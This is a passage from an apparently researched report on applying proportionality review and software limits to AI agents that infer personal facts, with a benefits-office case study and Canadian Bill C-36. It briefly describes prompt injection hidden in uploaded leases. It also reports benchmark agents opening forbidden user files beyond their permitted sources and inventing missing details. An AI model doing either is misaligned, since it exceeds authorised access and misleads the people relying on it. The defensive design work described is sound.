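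Even without such evidence, some of the aid's questions suit agents well. They cover which sensitive facts someone could infer from the data, whether staff can stop the process partway, and whether people can realistically inspect the results at the rate the system produces them. Two others apply directly to an agent that picks its next source based on its last inference: whether one model's results feed directly into another model or into future data collection, and whether a person decides before the system triggers more collection. Janjeva and colleagues also recommend monitoring the cumulative intrusion from connected systems, which separate assessments of each system could miss.

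Neither British form has a pass mark, and the panel says its questions have no right or wrong answers. An office could therefore answer every question at length and still approve whatever it had planned. The benefits office should combine the questions with the limits it has already set, such as the task statement and the minimum share of correct reports.

### A record for one inference

The following record is for an invented recipient who sent in a lease with a second name on it. A caseworker and the reviewer complete the first part before the agent opens the water readings, so that nobody can change the reasons to fit what the agent finds.

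| Part | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Purpose | Correct this recipient's payment if it is wrong because the office has not counted a partner's income; the task ends on 17 April |
| Before | Specific fact | A lease received on 2 March names a second adult; the caseworker read it without using the agent |
| Before | Question | Does another adult live at the address, and since when? |
| Before | Less intrusive steps | The recipient did not answer a letter of 3 March; the register shows nobody else at the address |
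| Before | Permitted sources | Benefit file, register, and monthly water totals for the past year |
| Before | Authorisation | A city lawyer outside the fraud team approved the request on 18 March at 10:40 |
| After | Sources opened | The three permitted sources, on 18 March between 11:05 and 11:07 |
| After | Conclusion | A second adult has probably lived there since November |
| After | Evidence for | The lease; water use has doubled since November |
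| After | Evidence against | The man on the lease is registered across town; a leak could explain the water use |
| After | Reliability | In tests of this model version, 62% of such reports would have led to a corrected payment |
| After | Human check | The recipient explained on 25 March that her brother had moved in; the caseworker confirmed this and left the payment unchanged |
| After | Notice and deletion | The office told her on 26 March which sources it had used, and will delete the conclusion once she can no longer file a complaint |

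The 62% comes from the earlier example, in which option B flagged 368 of the 2,000 recipients and found 304 partners. Of those partners, 228 earned enough to change the payment, and 228 is 62% of 368.

The agent should not write the whole record, because its account of what it read may be incomplete, as Wen and Li's experiment suggests. The list of opened sources should come from the system's log, and the reliability figure from the office's tests. The agent can draft the evidence for and against, with links that let the caseworker check each point.

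Recording the brother's explanation also helps the office monitor the agent. If caseworkers complete 300 such records and only 120 lead to a corrected payment, the true share of useful reports is probably well below the 62% from the tests. It is also below the pass mark of one half, so the office should stop using the agent for this type of conclusion until it knows why the share is so low.

The records are sensitive because together they list the people whom the office suspected of hiding a partner. The office should store them separately from the benefit files and prevent the agent from searching them. For long-term monitoring, the office needs only the type of conclusion, the model version and whether the conclusion was right, without the recipient's name.

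## Applying the test to companies and personal assistants

The benefits office has to respect constitutional rights because it is part of the state. Most AI agents belong to companies or work for individuals, who have no such duty. If an online shop's agent infers that a customer is pregnant, she cannot accuse the shop of an unreasonable search, because section 8 of the Canadian Charter protects her from intrusion by the state (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-36*, 2026).

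Proportionality review applies less directly to private parties than to governments. German courts let constitutional rights shape civil law, the European Court of Human Rights expects states to protect people from one another, and Canadian judges have read a similar test into a privacy statute.

### Germany: rights that shape civil law

In 1982 a German court convicted a man of murdering two people on a yacht. The news magazine *Der Spiegel* reported on the case and later put its reports in a free online archive. Years after the man's release, searches for his name returned the reports among the first results. The Federal Court of Justice refused to make the publisher change this, and he filed a constitutional complaint against the ruling.

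In *Right to be Forgotten I* (2019), the Federal Constitutional Court decided in his favour. Civil judges are part of the state, so they have to take basic rights into account even in disputes between private parties, which lawyers call the indirect effect of basic rights. But the publisher has rights too, here the freedom of the press, so it did not have to justify its archive as an authority would justify a database. The civil courts had to weigh one right against the other, and the Constitutional Court told them to consider compromises, such as keeping the reports in the archive but making them harder to find by name. Looking for such a compromise is similar to the necessity step.

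The judgment also covers inference. The Court held that informational self-determination protects people from private parties that use their data opaquely to assign them traits or profiles that they cannot influence and that matter for their place in society. A company's duties can come close to the state's if it holds a dominant position or provides the infrastructure for public communication. An agent run by a large platform would therefore face stricter review than one run by a local bakery.

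### Strasbourg: the duty to protect employees

In 2007 a Romanian company dismissed Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in charge of sales. It had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions, and then recorded his messages for about a week. The 45-page transcript included messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them about his health and sex life. Company rules forbade private use of its equipment, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

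The employer was a private company, so the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the Romanian courts had protected Bărbulescu's private life adequately. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), it held by eleven votes to six that they had not. It listed what national courts must check when an employer monitors staff:

- whether the employer told staff in advance that it might monitor them, and how;
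- how much it monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results;
- whether it had legitimate reasons, which must be stronger for reading messages than for recording who wrote to whom;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what the monitoring led to for the employee, and whether the employer used the results for its stated aim;
- whether there were adequate safeguards, especially against reading messages without prior notice.

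The list includes a legitimate aim and a form of necessity, and much of the rest concerns how serious the intrusion is. Employers could use it as a checklist for an agent, but they should change it to require reasons as strong as those for reading messages when an inference is just as revealing. For example, an agent might infer from only the times and recipients of messages that someone is about to resign.

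This route protects employees only indirectly. The judgment binds Romania, not the employer, and an employee has to go through the national courts before complaining to the European Court of Human Rights.

### Canada: a test for companies

Canada's Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) applies directly to companies. Section 5(3) allows them to handle personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances.

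In *Eastmond v Canadian Pacific Railway* (2004), a railway employee objected to cameras in a Toronto rail yard. The Federal Court adopted the Privacy Commissioner's four-question test, which asked whether the cameras were necessary to meet a specific need, whether they were likely to be effective, whether the loss of privacy was proportional to the benefit, and whether a less intrusive method was available. The Commissioner had concluded that the cameras failed, but the judge found that they passed, partly because managers looked at the recordings only after someone reported an incident.

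In *Turner v Telus* (2005), employees objected to a system that recognised their voices when they logged in to the company's network by phone. The Federal Court accepted the system, comparing voiceprints only with alternatives that offered the same security at comparable cost and operational benefit. The condition about cost now appears in a bill that would replace PIPEDA.

### What Bill C-36 would change

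The government introduced Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, on 15 June 2026, the third attempt at reform since 2020. In late August the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) listed the bill at second reading, with no debate yet. Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, expected its outcome to be decided in the autumn session. On 23 November the Privacy Commissioner still described PIPEDA to a parliamentary committee as the federal privacy law for the private sector. If the bill passes, companies may still have years to prepare, since Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) gives its expected effective date as about 2030.

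For AI agents, the most important change may be to the definition of personal information. It would expressly include inferred information about an identifiable person, according to the law firm Osler's guide to the bill, *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026). A shop that inferred a customer was probably pregnant could no longer argue that this was its own opinion and not her data. She could in principle also ask to see the inference, have it corrected or have it deleted, because the bill gives people these rights over their personal information.

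It is less clear whether a company that draws an inference "collects" it. Section 13 limits collection to what is necessary for the purposes the company has recorded. If drawing an inference is not collection, this limit would apply only to the data the company started with. Section 12 would still apply because it also covers use, and an agent uses a customer's purchase data when it draws a conclusion from it. Blaney McMurtry (2026), another law firm, points out that section 12 would test how a company handles data as well as why. An agent with a proper purpose could therefore still breach it by reading far too much data.

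Osler's *Key obligations by theme* (2026) sets out the five factors in section 12(2) and notes that they largely codify the test the courts developed under PIPEDA. Most of these factors resemble a step of proportionality review.

| Factor in section 12(2) | Closest constitutional step | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the information | Seriousness of the interference, which counts in balancing | The factor concerns the information, while German judges also look at the method and the number of people |
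| Legitimate business needs | Legitimate aim | A company may act in its own interest |
| How effective the practice is | Suitability | The factor looks at how well the practice works, not just whether it can help at all |
| Less intrusive means at comparable cost and with comparable benefits | Necessity | An alternative that costs much more does not count |
| Loss of privacy in proportion to the benefits | Balancing | The company's measures to reduce the loss count in its favour |

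The bill may set a stricter standard for effectiveness than constitutional law does. The German search for terrorist "sleepers" passed the suitability step although it apparently exposed none. Under the bill, a bank would struggle to argue that an agent with a similar record was effective.

In other respects the bill is more lenient than proportionality review, where a measure that fails one step fails the whole test. Section 12(2) lists factors for a single overall judgement, so a company could probably do badly on one and still pass. The list is also open, which lets a regulator consider other things, such as secrecy, but makes the result harder to predict. A government also bears the burden of justifying a limit on a Charter right, whereas the new regulator would need reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the rules before issuing a notice against it.

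### The price of a less intrusive method

Suppose a phone company wants to stop people from opening accounts under false names. It could pay $200,000 a year for an agent that searches the web for applicants and infers whether they are who they claim to be. It could instead have staff call each applicant back, which stops just as much fraud but costs $600,000. A Canadian authority could rarely rely on the saving alone. Under the bill, the company could reply that it does not have to consider the calls because their cost is not comparable.

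The necessity step compared options by their usefulness *U(m)* and allowed a small loss *t* from the best score *u*. The bill adds a condition about cost. An alternative *m* counts only if

*U(m) ≥ u − t* and *C(m) ≤ c + k*

where *C(m)* is what the alternative costs, *c* is what the company's own method costs, and *k* is the extra amount the company should have to pay for privacy. The word "comparable" sets neither *t* nor *k*.

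There is a good argument for some limit on cost. Unlike a state, a company cannot raise taxes, and as the German judgment recognises, it has rights of its own. A corner shop should not have to triple its security budget to avoid a minor intrusion. But the qualifier works badly when the intrusive method keeps getting cheaper. If the price of the phone company's agent falls to $50,000, the calls go from costing three times as much as the agent to twelve times as much, even though the price of the calls has not changed and the agent is just as intrusive. The agent that Lermen and colleagues tested cost only a few dollars a person, and few methods that involve human staff are that cheap.

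A regulator could reduce the problem by setting a higher *k* for more serious intrusions. The phone company might then have to spend little to avoid an address check, but a lot to avoid reading applicants' social media posts.

### Penalties and who imposes them

A company that breaches the appropriate-purposes rule in section 12(1) could face a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $60 million. People affected by a breach could also sue for damages. The previous bill had left this rule out of its penalty system.

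The bill would move enforcement from the Privacy Commissioner, who is independent of the government, to a new commission whose members the government appoints. *Canada's proposed new privacy law* (privacylawyer.ca, 2026), written by a Canadian lawyer, predicts that the new regulator will be less independent and doubts that this is a good idea. Independence matters more when a regulator applies an open list of factors than when it applies a precise rule, because the regulator has more discretion. Companies could, however, ask other members of the commission to review a penalty and then appeal to the Federal Court.

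### Personalised pricing

Some companies may use personal information to estimate how much each customer is willing to pay. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the Standing Committee* (2026) warns that this could exploit people who urgently need a product or have few alternatives, and who may not know why they see a higher price. The office had received no complaints about the practice, possibly because customers seldom notice it. The office plans to issue guidance on how current law applies.

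Suppose an online shop sells shoes for $50 that cost it $40. Its agent infers that 300 customers are in a hurry and charges them $60, which they all pay. It infers that 200 others cannot afford $50 and offers them the shoes for $45, which they accept. The shop makes an extra $3,000 in profit from the first group and $1,000 from the second.

The agent is clearly effective, and the shop's wish for more revenue may count as a legitimate business need. Less intrusive means could replace only part of the scheme. A discount code that anyone can request would reach many of the 200 without any inference about their finances. But no gentler method would bring in the $3,000, because that money depends on knowing who is in a hurry. If the shop may define its need as higher revenue, the necessity factor favours the most exploitative part of the scheme.

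The last factor should therefore decide the case. The $3,000 is a gain for the shop and an equal loss for its customers, so it is hard to see how it could justify any loss of privacy. The $1,000 is different because both sides benefit. But section 12(2) refers only to "the benefits" without specifying whose, and a shop that counts only its own would reach $4,000.

The shop would also need consent unless an exception applied. The bill has exceptions for certain business activities and for legitimate interests, but neither applies if the company uses the information to influence the person's behaviour or decisions. The privacylawyer.ca article asks whether this includes search rankings, video recommendations and advertisements. For prices, a literal reading might rule out the exceptions for the discount but not for the surcharge, because the $45 offer is plainly meant to change a decision,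 while the shop could argue that the customers who paid $60 would have bought the shoes anyway. The shop would still have to show that its interest outweighed the harm to customers, which it could hardly do for the surcharge.

When the government introduced the bill, The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data* reported that details of its restrictions on surveillance pricing were still missing. CCLA, a Canadian civil liberties association, argues that the ban on some kinds of that pricing only restates what federal law has required for over twenty-five years. If so, the penalties would be the main change.

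### Clearview AI and public photographs

The American company Clearview AI copied more than three billion images from the internet, many of them from social media, and turned the faces into a database that police could search with a photograph. In 2021 Canada's Privacy Commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that it had broken Canadian privacy laws. Clearview argued that the pictures were public and that its tool helped the police. The commissioners replied that it needed people's consent and that its purpose was inappropriate even with consent. They described that purpose as a private company's mass identification and surveillance of people, most of whom had never had anything to do with a crime.

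In 2024 a British Columbia court upheld the province's order against Clearview. In 2025 an Alberta court reviewing that province's order agreed that Clearview had no reasonable purpose, but found part of Alberta's privacy law unconstitutional. The law required consent for using most public information on the internet, a requirement that would also have affected ordinary search engines. The judge held that this limited freedom of expression more than the government could justify.

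The Alberta ruling shows that companies can also use proportionality review to challenge the laws that protect people from them. The same issue could arise with Bill C-36. The Department of Justice Canada acknowledges that the bill's restrictions could limit companies' commercial expression but considers the restrictions proportionate.

The ruling suggests that the purpose test still applies to agents when consent is not required. A company may be free to view a public photograph, but it needs an acceptable reason to identify someone from it. A recruiter's agent that searches applicants' holiday pictures for signs of illness would fail the test for the same reason as Clearview, even if it searched the pictures of only twenty people.

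### An assistant that reads its user's mail

Suppose a man lets an AI assistant read his mail so that it can arrange his appointments. A friend writes that she would rather not have wine at dinner. A few weeks later she mentions that she cannot travel in the autumn and asks whether any flats in his building have a second bedroom. The assistant infers that she is pregnant, although she has not told him and he has not asked.

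The man's aim is to arrange a dinner. The assistant needs to know when his friend is free and that she does not want wine, but not why. The company that runs the assistant may have other aims, such as improving its product or selling advertising. It should have to justify these separately. Otherwise, it could use the man's harmless errand as a reason to profile everyone who writes to him.

The bill would partly separate the two. It holds an organisation accountable for information if the organisation decides to collect it and determines the purposes. A company that designs its assistant to keep a profile of each correspondent would be making that decision. If the man gives the instruction, the company might say that it only provides a service. The bill has lighter duties for service providers, but it defines them as working for another organisation. That definition fits an assistant in an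 office better than one that helps a private person.

The man's consent settles what the assistant may do with his own information, but he cannot consent for his friend. She chose to write to him and has to expect that he will read her messages and perhaps guess something from them, but she may not know that he has an assistant. Under the bill, implied consent depends on what a person would reasonably expect and how sensitive the information is. Her implied consent might cover using her messages to find a free evening, but would hardly cover drawing a conclusion about a pregnancy. If she wrote about her son's trouble at school, the bill would treat that information as sensitive because he is a child.

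The exceptions to consent do not help the company much either. One covers activities needed to provide a service that "the individual" has requested, but the friend has requested nothing. The exception for legitimate interests could cover sorting her messages, as long as the company first assesses the effects on her and reduces the risks. It is unlikely to cover inferring the pregnancy, because a reasonable person would not expect a scheduling tool to look for one.

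The German comparison with manual work suggests a sensible limit. The assistant could mention what the man would probably have noticed by reading the message himself, such as that his friend sounds upset. It should not combine years of messages to find out what she has chosen not to tell him.

### What the exemption for personal use leaves uncovered

Privacy laws generally do not apply to what people do in their private lives. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation exempts purely personal or household activities, and PIPEDA similarly exempts personal or domestic purposes. The man therefore breaks neither law if he asks his assistant whether his friend is pregnant.

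The EU's Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly. It held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that the exemption did not cover a church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page, and in *Ryneš* (2014) that it did not cover a homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. The man would probably lose the exemption if he published the assistant's conclusion, and a landlord could not rely on the exemption to analyse a tenant's messages.

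The EU regulation also applies to companies that provide the means for personal activities, so the assistant's supplier cannot rely on its customer's exemption. But if the man downloaded a model and ran it on his own laptop, no company would handle his friend's messages, and neither he nor the model's developer would have to justify what the assistant infers from them.

The exemption has a good reason behind it, since people have always drawn conclusions from letters, and a law restricting what they may think about their friends would itself be a serious intrusion. But an AI assistant again increases the scale of what can be inferred. A man with 600 correspondents could not remember fifteen years of their messages, but his assistant could go through them all and list who has been ill, in debt or unfaithful. The duty to protect private life might eventually require states to respond, though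 the Strasbourg court would probably leave them a wide margin of appreciation in deciding how.

The gap is most serious when the user and the sender have opposing interests. Suppose the man wants to buy an acquaintance's car and asks how low the seller would go. The assistant finds an old message from the seller about a missed mortgage payment and advises the man to offer half the asking price, which is personalised pricing by the customer. A company running the assistant could not use either exception in Bill C-36, because the inference is meant to influence the seller's decision. But if the assistant ran on the man's laptop, privacy law would not protect the seller.

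## Building the limits into software

An agent's operator can write a limit into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow it, or surround the model with software that blocks the forbidden step. The benefits office can use such software to restrict what the agent reads, which operations it runs, what it states or stores, and how the office uses the agent's conclusions.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, issued guidance on agentic AI in February 2026, after a similar analysis by the UK Information Commissioner's Office, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends measures at all four points, partly to reduce intrusions enough to pass "a proportionality analysis". It also warns against accumulating measures without evidence that they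 work.

### Contextual integrity, the idea behind the tests

Most tests of how agents handle personal data rely on contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 law review article. It defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of its setting, rather than as secrecy. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information, and the terms on which the sender passes it on. A woman who tells her doctor that she is pregnant expects the doctor to keep it confidential. If the doctor passed the same fact to the benefits office, that flow would break the norms of medicine.

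The theory resembles purpose limitation, but the benchmarks that apply it only label each flow as appropriate or inappropriate. A court conducting a proportionality review can allow a flow that breaks the usual norms if the reason is good enough.

These benchmarks also often rely on a language model to decide what the norms are. In Bagdasarian and colleagues' test, Gemini Ultra labeled it appropriate to share holiday preferences at a job interview, on the grounds that the employer might need them to plan shifts. High scores therefore show agreement with the benchmark's labels, which recipients of benefits might disagree with.

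### What instructions and training achieve

The easiest limit to add is an instruction telling the model to respect privacy. Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AgentDAM* on 246 tasks in working copies of a discussion forum, a shopping site and a site for software developers. In one task, the agent had to comment on a colleague's code after reading a chat that also mentioned someone's upcoming absence. GPT-4o left out such irrelevant details in 63.8% of tasks. Adding detailed privacy instructions and worked examples raised this to 91.5% but lowered its task success rate from 45.5% to 41.5%.

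The instructions reduced leaks in forum posts but not in comments on code. At least one model leaked something in 89 of the 96 forum-post tasks without the instructions, and in 18 with them. For comments on code, the number rose from 10 to 11 out of 20. A model's answers about privacy are also a poor guide to how it behaves. GPT-4o mini scored 89% when the researchers asked whether it could share the details, but 54% when it carried out the tasks. The Llama models did better in the tasks than in their answers.

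An assistant that remembers its user has more personal information that it could leak. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented ten people with an average of 147 personal facts each and asked models to write messages on their behalf, for example to a landlord or a loan officer. Each fact could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another. They counted a fact as leaked if the model revealed it in any of five attempts at any task where it was inappropriate.

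| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The model that leaked the least unnecessary information also omitted the most necessary information. Privacy instructions did not solve the problem, because the models tended to share either everything or nothing. They could usually identify which area of life was relevant, but not which details within it. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts and leaked 14.3% of the unnecessary ones.

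Leaks also accumulate. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. If the chance of a leak is *p* in each case and the cases are independent, the chance of at least one leak in *n* cases is *1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*. An agent that states a forbidden conclusion in one case in a thousand would have an 86% chance of doing so at least once among the benefits office's 2,000 recipients.

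Developers can also train a model to handle such cases better. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a method that has the model reason about contextual integrity before it answers, then uses reinforcement learning on artificial examples to improve that reasoning. Such training could teach distinctions that are hard to put into an instruction. But later training may undo it. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it disclose private details from memory unprompted, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. The office cannot see what its supplier does in training, so it should use instructions and training only to supplement limits it can enforce itself.

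### What the agent may read

The strongest limit is to keep data away from the agent. The office could do this with a gateway, a program through which every request for data has to pass:

1. A caseworker opens a case, and the reviewer approves it.
2. The gateway issues a temporary key for one recipient, certain sources and a fixed period.
3. When the agent requests a record, the gateway compares the request with the key.
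4. If they match, the gateway removes any fields the task does not need and passes on the rest.
5. When the case closes, the key stops working.

This carries out much of the necessity step, because the office can leave out every source and field that its tests showed it doesn't need. Staab and colleagues distinguish suppressing a field from generalising it, or making it less precise. The gateway could suppress health details and turn hourly water readings into monthly totals. It could also answer a question without handing over the record. In the AEPD's example, an organisation that needs to know whether an employee is on a guest list can ask the organiser instead of downloading the whole list. Similarly, the register could confirm whether another adult is registered at an address without sending the agent a list of everyone who ever lived there.

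Fixed rules work for registers and tables, but letters and caseworkers' notes have no fields to remove. AirGapAgent, a system built by Bagdasarian and colleagues, is a possible model for such data, though they tested it on simple lists of facts. It divides the work between two language models. The first reads the user's task and data and selects what the task requires. The second deals with the outside party and sees only the selection. Messages from outside never reach the first model, so they cannot cause it to release more. If the outside party needs something else, the user decides whether to share it.

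The researchers tried this with Gemini Ultra on 20 invented people, 26 facts about each, and eight tasks such as booking a table. With ordinary questions, the divided system protected 96.8% of the facts it should have withheld, compared with 88.5% for a single model. But it gave only 83.9% of the answers it should have given, compared with 91.6% for the single model, so the gain in privacy was about as large as the loss of usefulness. Separation helped far more when the other side used tricks, such as claiming that aliens would attack Earth unless the agent answered. The single model then protected only 33.1% of the private facts, while the divided system protected 93.2%.

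This mechanism is weaker when the task is vague. When the researchers gave the first model only a general area instead of the specific task, protection against ordinary questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. The office's narrow task statement is therefore part of the technical protection too. The mechanism can also fail when a model infers the withheld data. A model that never receives someone's name or gender can sometimes guess both from an email address.

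The most common accident may occur when an agent has permission to use only a few sources but can still reach others. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents using six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, fill in web forms for job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical appointments. Each agent received a short summary of the user's details but could also open the user's other files and accounts. When a form requested something the summary lacked, agents often searched those other sources and submitted private details they had found while searching.

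Telling the agents which sources they could use only partly solved the problem. On medical forms whose wording encouraged extra detail, these instructions ended unauthorised disclosure, but task success fell from 41.7% to about 30%. The agents also kept opening the forbidden files, although they stopped submitting what they found there. For the benefits office, opening such files would still be an interference, because the agent would have read the records and could have drawn conclusions from them.

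The agents did better with complete information. When the forms were ordinary and the summary covered every requested field, the six models completed 83.3% of the tasks and disclosed nothing unauthorised. The office should therefore supply everything that the permitted questions require and block the rest at the gateway. It should also accept "unknown" as an answer. In the job application test, three models invented an email address every time the summary lacked one, and an agent could similarly invent the month in which a partner moved in if that information were missing.

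### Which operations the agent may run

An agent with access to only three sources can still search them intrusively. The office can replace unrestricted searching with a short list of functions, such as "get twelve monthly water totals for this address". For each request, the software checks that the function is on the list, that the address belongs to the case, and that the agent has searches left. Once the agent reaches its limit, it must stop until a caseworker approves more searches. The AEPD recommends approved lists of services, rigid formats for requests and hard limits on the number of steps.

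These restrictions mainly affect the balancing step. A cap limits how long the software can keep matching records without human prompting, which is one of the factors the German court uses to judge seriousness. Restricting each search to one address also prevents open-ended searches for anyone with unusual water use.

Tests with volunteers can help set the cap. Suppose 95% of the agent's correct reports need no more than six searches. A cap of six would miss about 15 of the 304 partners that option B finds among the 2,000 recipients, unless caseworkers approve further searches. The office can decide whether this loss is acceptable the same way it chose its tolerance for less intrusive options.

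An agent can easily exceed a cap by accident. If it hands part of its work to another agent with its own counter, the two can run twelve searches under a cap of six. Restarting after an error may reset the counter, and a single request for a whole street may count as one search. The software should therefore keep one counter per case, shared by all agents and preserved across restarts, and count the people whose records it returns as well as the requests.

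The AEPD also describes a "Rule of 2" from computer security. Without human supervision, an agent should do at most two of three things: process unchecked input, access sensitive information, and take actions automatically. The benefits agent reads sensitive files, and an uploaded lease could contain hidden instructions to report somebody else. If the agent reads such documents, it should therefore not be able to change a payment or send a letter by itself. The AEPD treats the rule as a minimum for security, and an agent that follows it could still read far too much.

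### What the agent may state or store

The office can control the agent's conclusions by having it fill in a form instead of writing free text. The form could have a field for whether a second adult lives at the address (yes, no or unclear), a field for the month, and space for evidence on each side. It would have no field for pregnancy or debt. The form would apply the earlier steps of the test by letting the agent answer only questions that serve the stated aim and report only types of conclusion that have passed the office's accuracy test.

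The space for evidence contains free text, so it still needs a check. Cheong and colleagues tested such a check on their web forms. Before the agent submitted a form, another model, GPT-5.5, compared each field with the user's summary and cleared optional fields whose contents did not come from the summary. In 120 runs with three models, a score combining the range and sensitivity of unauthorised disclosures fell from 32.4% to 1.2%. Task success stayed at 65%.

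The checker left required fields alone, which kept success from falling but also let some disclosures through. GPT-5.4 filled in a required field about work experience with an employer's name that was not in the summary, and the checker could not remove the name without risking the application. The evidence field on the office's form would have the same weakness. A checker that looks only for forbidden words would also miss hints like those Huang and colleagues found in GPT-6.1 Sol's messages. The office can reduce both problems by having software fill in most of the evidence from the records, with entries such as "water use: 4 cubic metres in October, 8 in November".

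Stored notes need their own limits, because notes that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, wrote 288 artificial histories in which no single conversation reveals a secret. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment, later mentions the code used to book it, and later still finds a directory that lists the code as a counselling programme. The researchers then gave an assistant an ordinary task and told it not to volunteer private facts. It revealed the whole secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on which of six memory systems it used, and in 22.9% of cases when it could read the full history. The assistant ran on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, so these rates may not apply to the agents that offices are likely to use.

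A filter that checks each note as the agent writes it would miss these secrets, because the later notes do not exist yet. Separating an agent's memory by task, case or user, as the AEPD advises, protects people better. The benefits office could go further and erase all notes when a case closes. The agent could then no longer use what it learned from earlier cases, but it would have little need to, because the questions are fixed.

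Within a case, the source labels from the task statement can restrict where information goes. The software keeps a list of the labels on everything the agent has read and attaches all of them to any text the agent then writes, because it cannot reliably determine which record influenced which sentence. Before saving or sending the text, the software checks whether the destination satisfies the strictest label.

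The drawback is that labels soon cover everything. Once the agent has read the water totals, even its note saying "call back on Tuesday" carries the utility's restrictions. Staff who meet too many pointless blocks will look for a way around them, for example by copying text into an email without its label. Keeping cases short helps, because each new case starts with an empty list of labels.

### What the office may use a conclusion for

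A correct conclusion can still do harm if the office uses it for another purpose. A report that a second adult has moved in could interest the tax office, a landlord or the department that collects parking fines. The software can show the report only to the assigned caseworker, refuse requests from other departments and delete the report on a set date. These restrictions enforce purpose limitation and also affect balancing, because an interference is less serious if people have less to fear from it.

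The agent should have no connection to the payment system. To change a payment, a caseworker would have to enter a reason and evidence other than the agent's report, such as the recipient's answer. The AEPD points out that EU law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions significantly affect them, as cutting their benefits presumably would.

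A requirement for human approval can easily become a formality. According to the AEPD, reviewers need the authority to change the result, suitable training, independence from pressure, the relevant information and enough time. Option B would produce 368 reports from the 2,000 cases. Reviewing them at two hours each would take one caseworker more than four months. At ten minutes each, it would take less than two weeks, but the caseworker could do little more than agree with the agent.

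Cheong and colleagues argue that approval just before an agent submits a form comes too late, because the agent has already opened the private sources and the form looks complete. In the benefits office, a person should therefore approve access to the water totals before the agent opens them, and should also decide what to do with the result.

Software cannot control what people remember or repeat. A caseworker may mention a report to a colleague, or a manager may ask for a list of everyone the agent has flagged. The office can log who opens each report and prevent bulk exports, but it also needs rules for its staff and someone to enforce them.

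### A configuration for option B

The settings below would apply to one of the 2,000 recipients about whom the office has specific facts. The numbers are illustrative.

| Setting | Value | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to start | A specific fact that a caseworker found without the agent | Person; software only checks that the entry exists |
| Approval | A reviewer outside the fraud team agrees before the agent receives a key | Person decides; software withholds the key |
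| People | One recipient and her declared address | Software |
| Benefit file | Address, household and payment fields; no health details, notes or uploaded documents | Software, after a person has chosen the fields |
| Population register | Whether another adult is registered at the address, and since when | Software |
| Water use | Twelve monthly totals | Software |
| Other sources | None; no internet access | Software |
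| Searches | Six per case, shared by all agents working on it | Software; a person can approve more |
| Report | Second adult: yes, no or unclear; since which month; evidence for and against | Software for the format; a person checks the free text |
| Memory | The software erases all notes when the case closes, after thirty days at the latest | Software |
| Payment | No change until the recipient has had a chance to explain | Person; the agent has no access to the payment system |
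| Suspension | The agent stops if the model changes or too few reports lead to a corrected payment | Software stops it; a person decides whether to restart |

Software can enforce most of the limits on data because they concern sources, fields and numbers. It cannot judge whether the starting fact is a good reason for suspicion or whether a caseworker took the recipient's explanation seriously.

The office would also have to repeat its accuracy tests with these settings. Option B's error rates come from an agent that could read whole benefit files, including notes and uploaded documents. Without the notes and documents, the agent may find fewer than 304 partners and may wrongly flag more or fewer than 64 people. If fewer than half of its reports would then lead to a corrected payment, the office should not use it, even though the new settings make it less intrusive.

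## Where the template fails

The settings for option B limit what one agent may do in one case. The benefits office could follow all of them and still harm people, because proportionality review examines a known measure applied to an identifiable person who can complain about it. AI agents often cause harm when one of those conditions is missing. The weighing can also go wrong, especially if the office delegates it to a language model.

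### Inferences that add up

Proportionality review can approve each system separately and miss what the systems reveal together. Suppose the city's other departments copy the benefits office. The housing department's agent infers who will fall behind on rent, the school service's agent infers which children have trouble at home, and the parking office's agent infers where drivers spend the night. Each department has a narrow aim and passes all four steps. But a woman who claims benefits, rents a city flat and has a child and a car is in all four systems. Together they cover most of her life, although nobody decided that the city should know so much about her. The earlier experiments showed a similar problem, where combining agents' answers leaked information.

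The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 2 March 2010* struck down a law that required phone and internet companies to keep records for six months of who had contacted whom, when and from where, for practically the whole population. The Court found the law's rules on security, use and transparency too weak, but it did not rule out such retention altogether. EU law has since set stricter limits.

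The Court also limited total surveillance. The state may not register everything citizens do in exercising their freedoms, and once it has ordered the retention of phone records, it has "considerably less leeway" to order other data collection without specific grounds. The legal scholar Alexander Roßnagel named this idea the overall surveillance account, under which legislators should add up existing surveillance powers before creating a new one.

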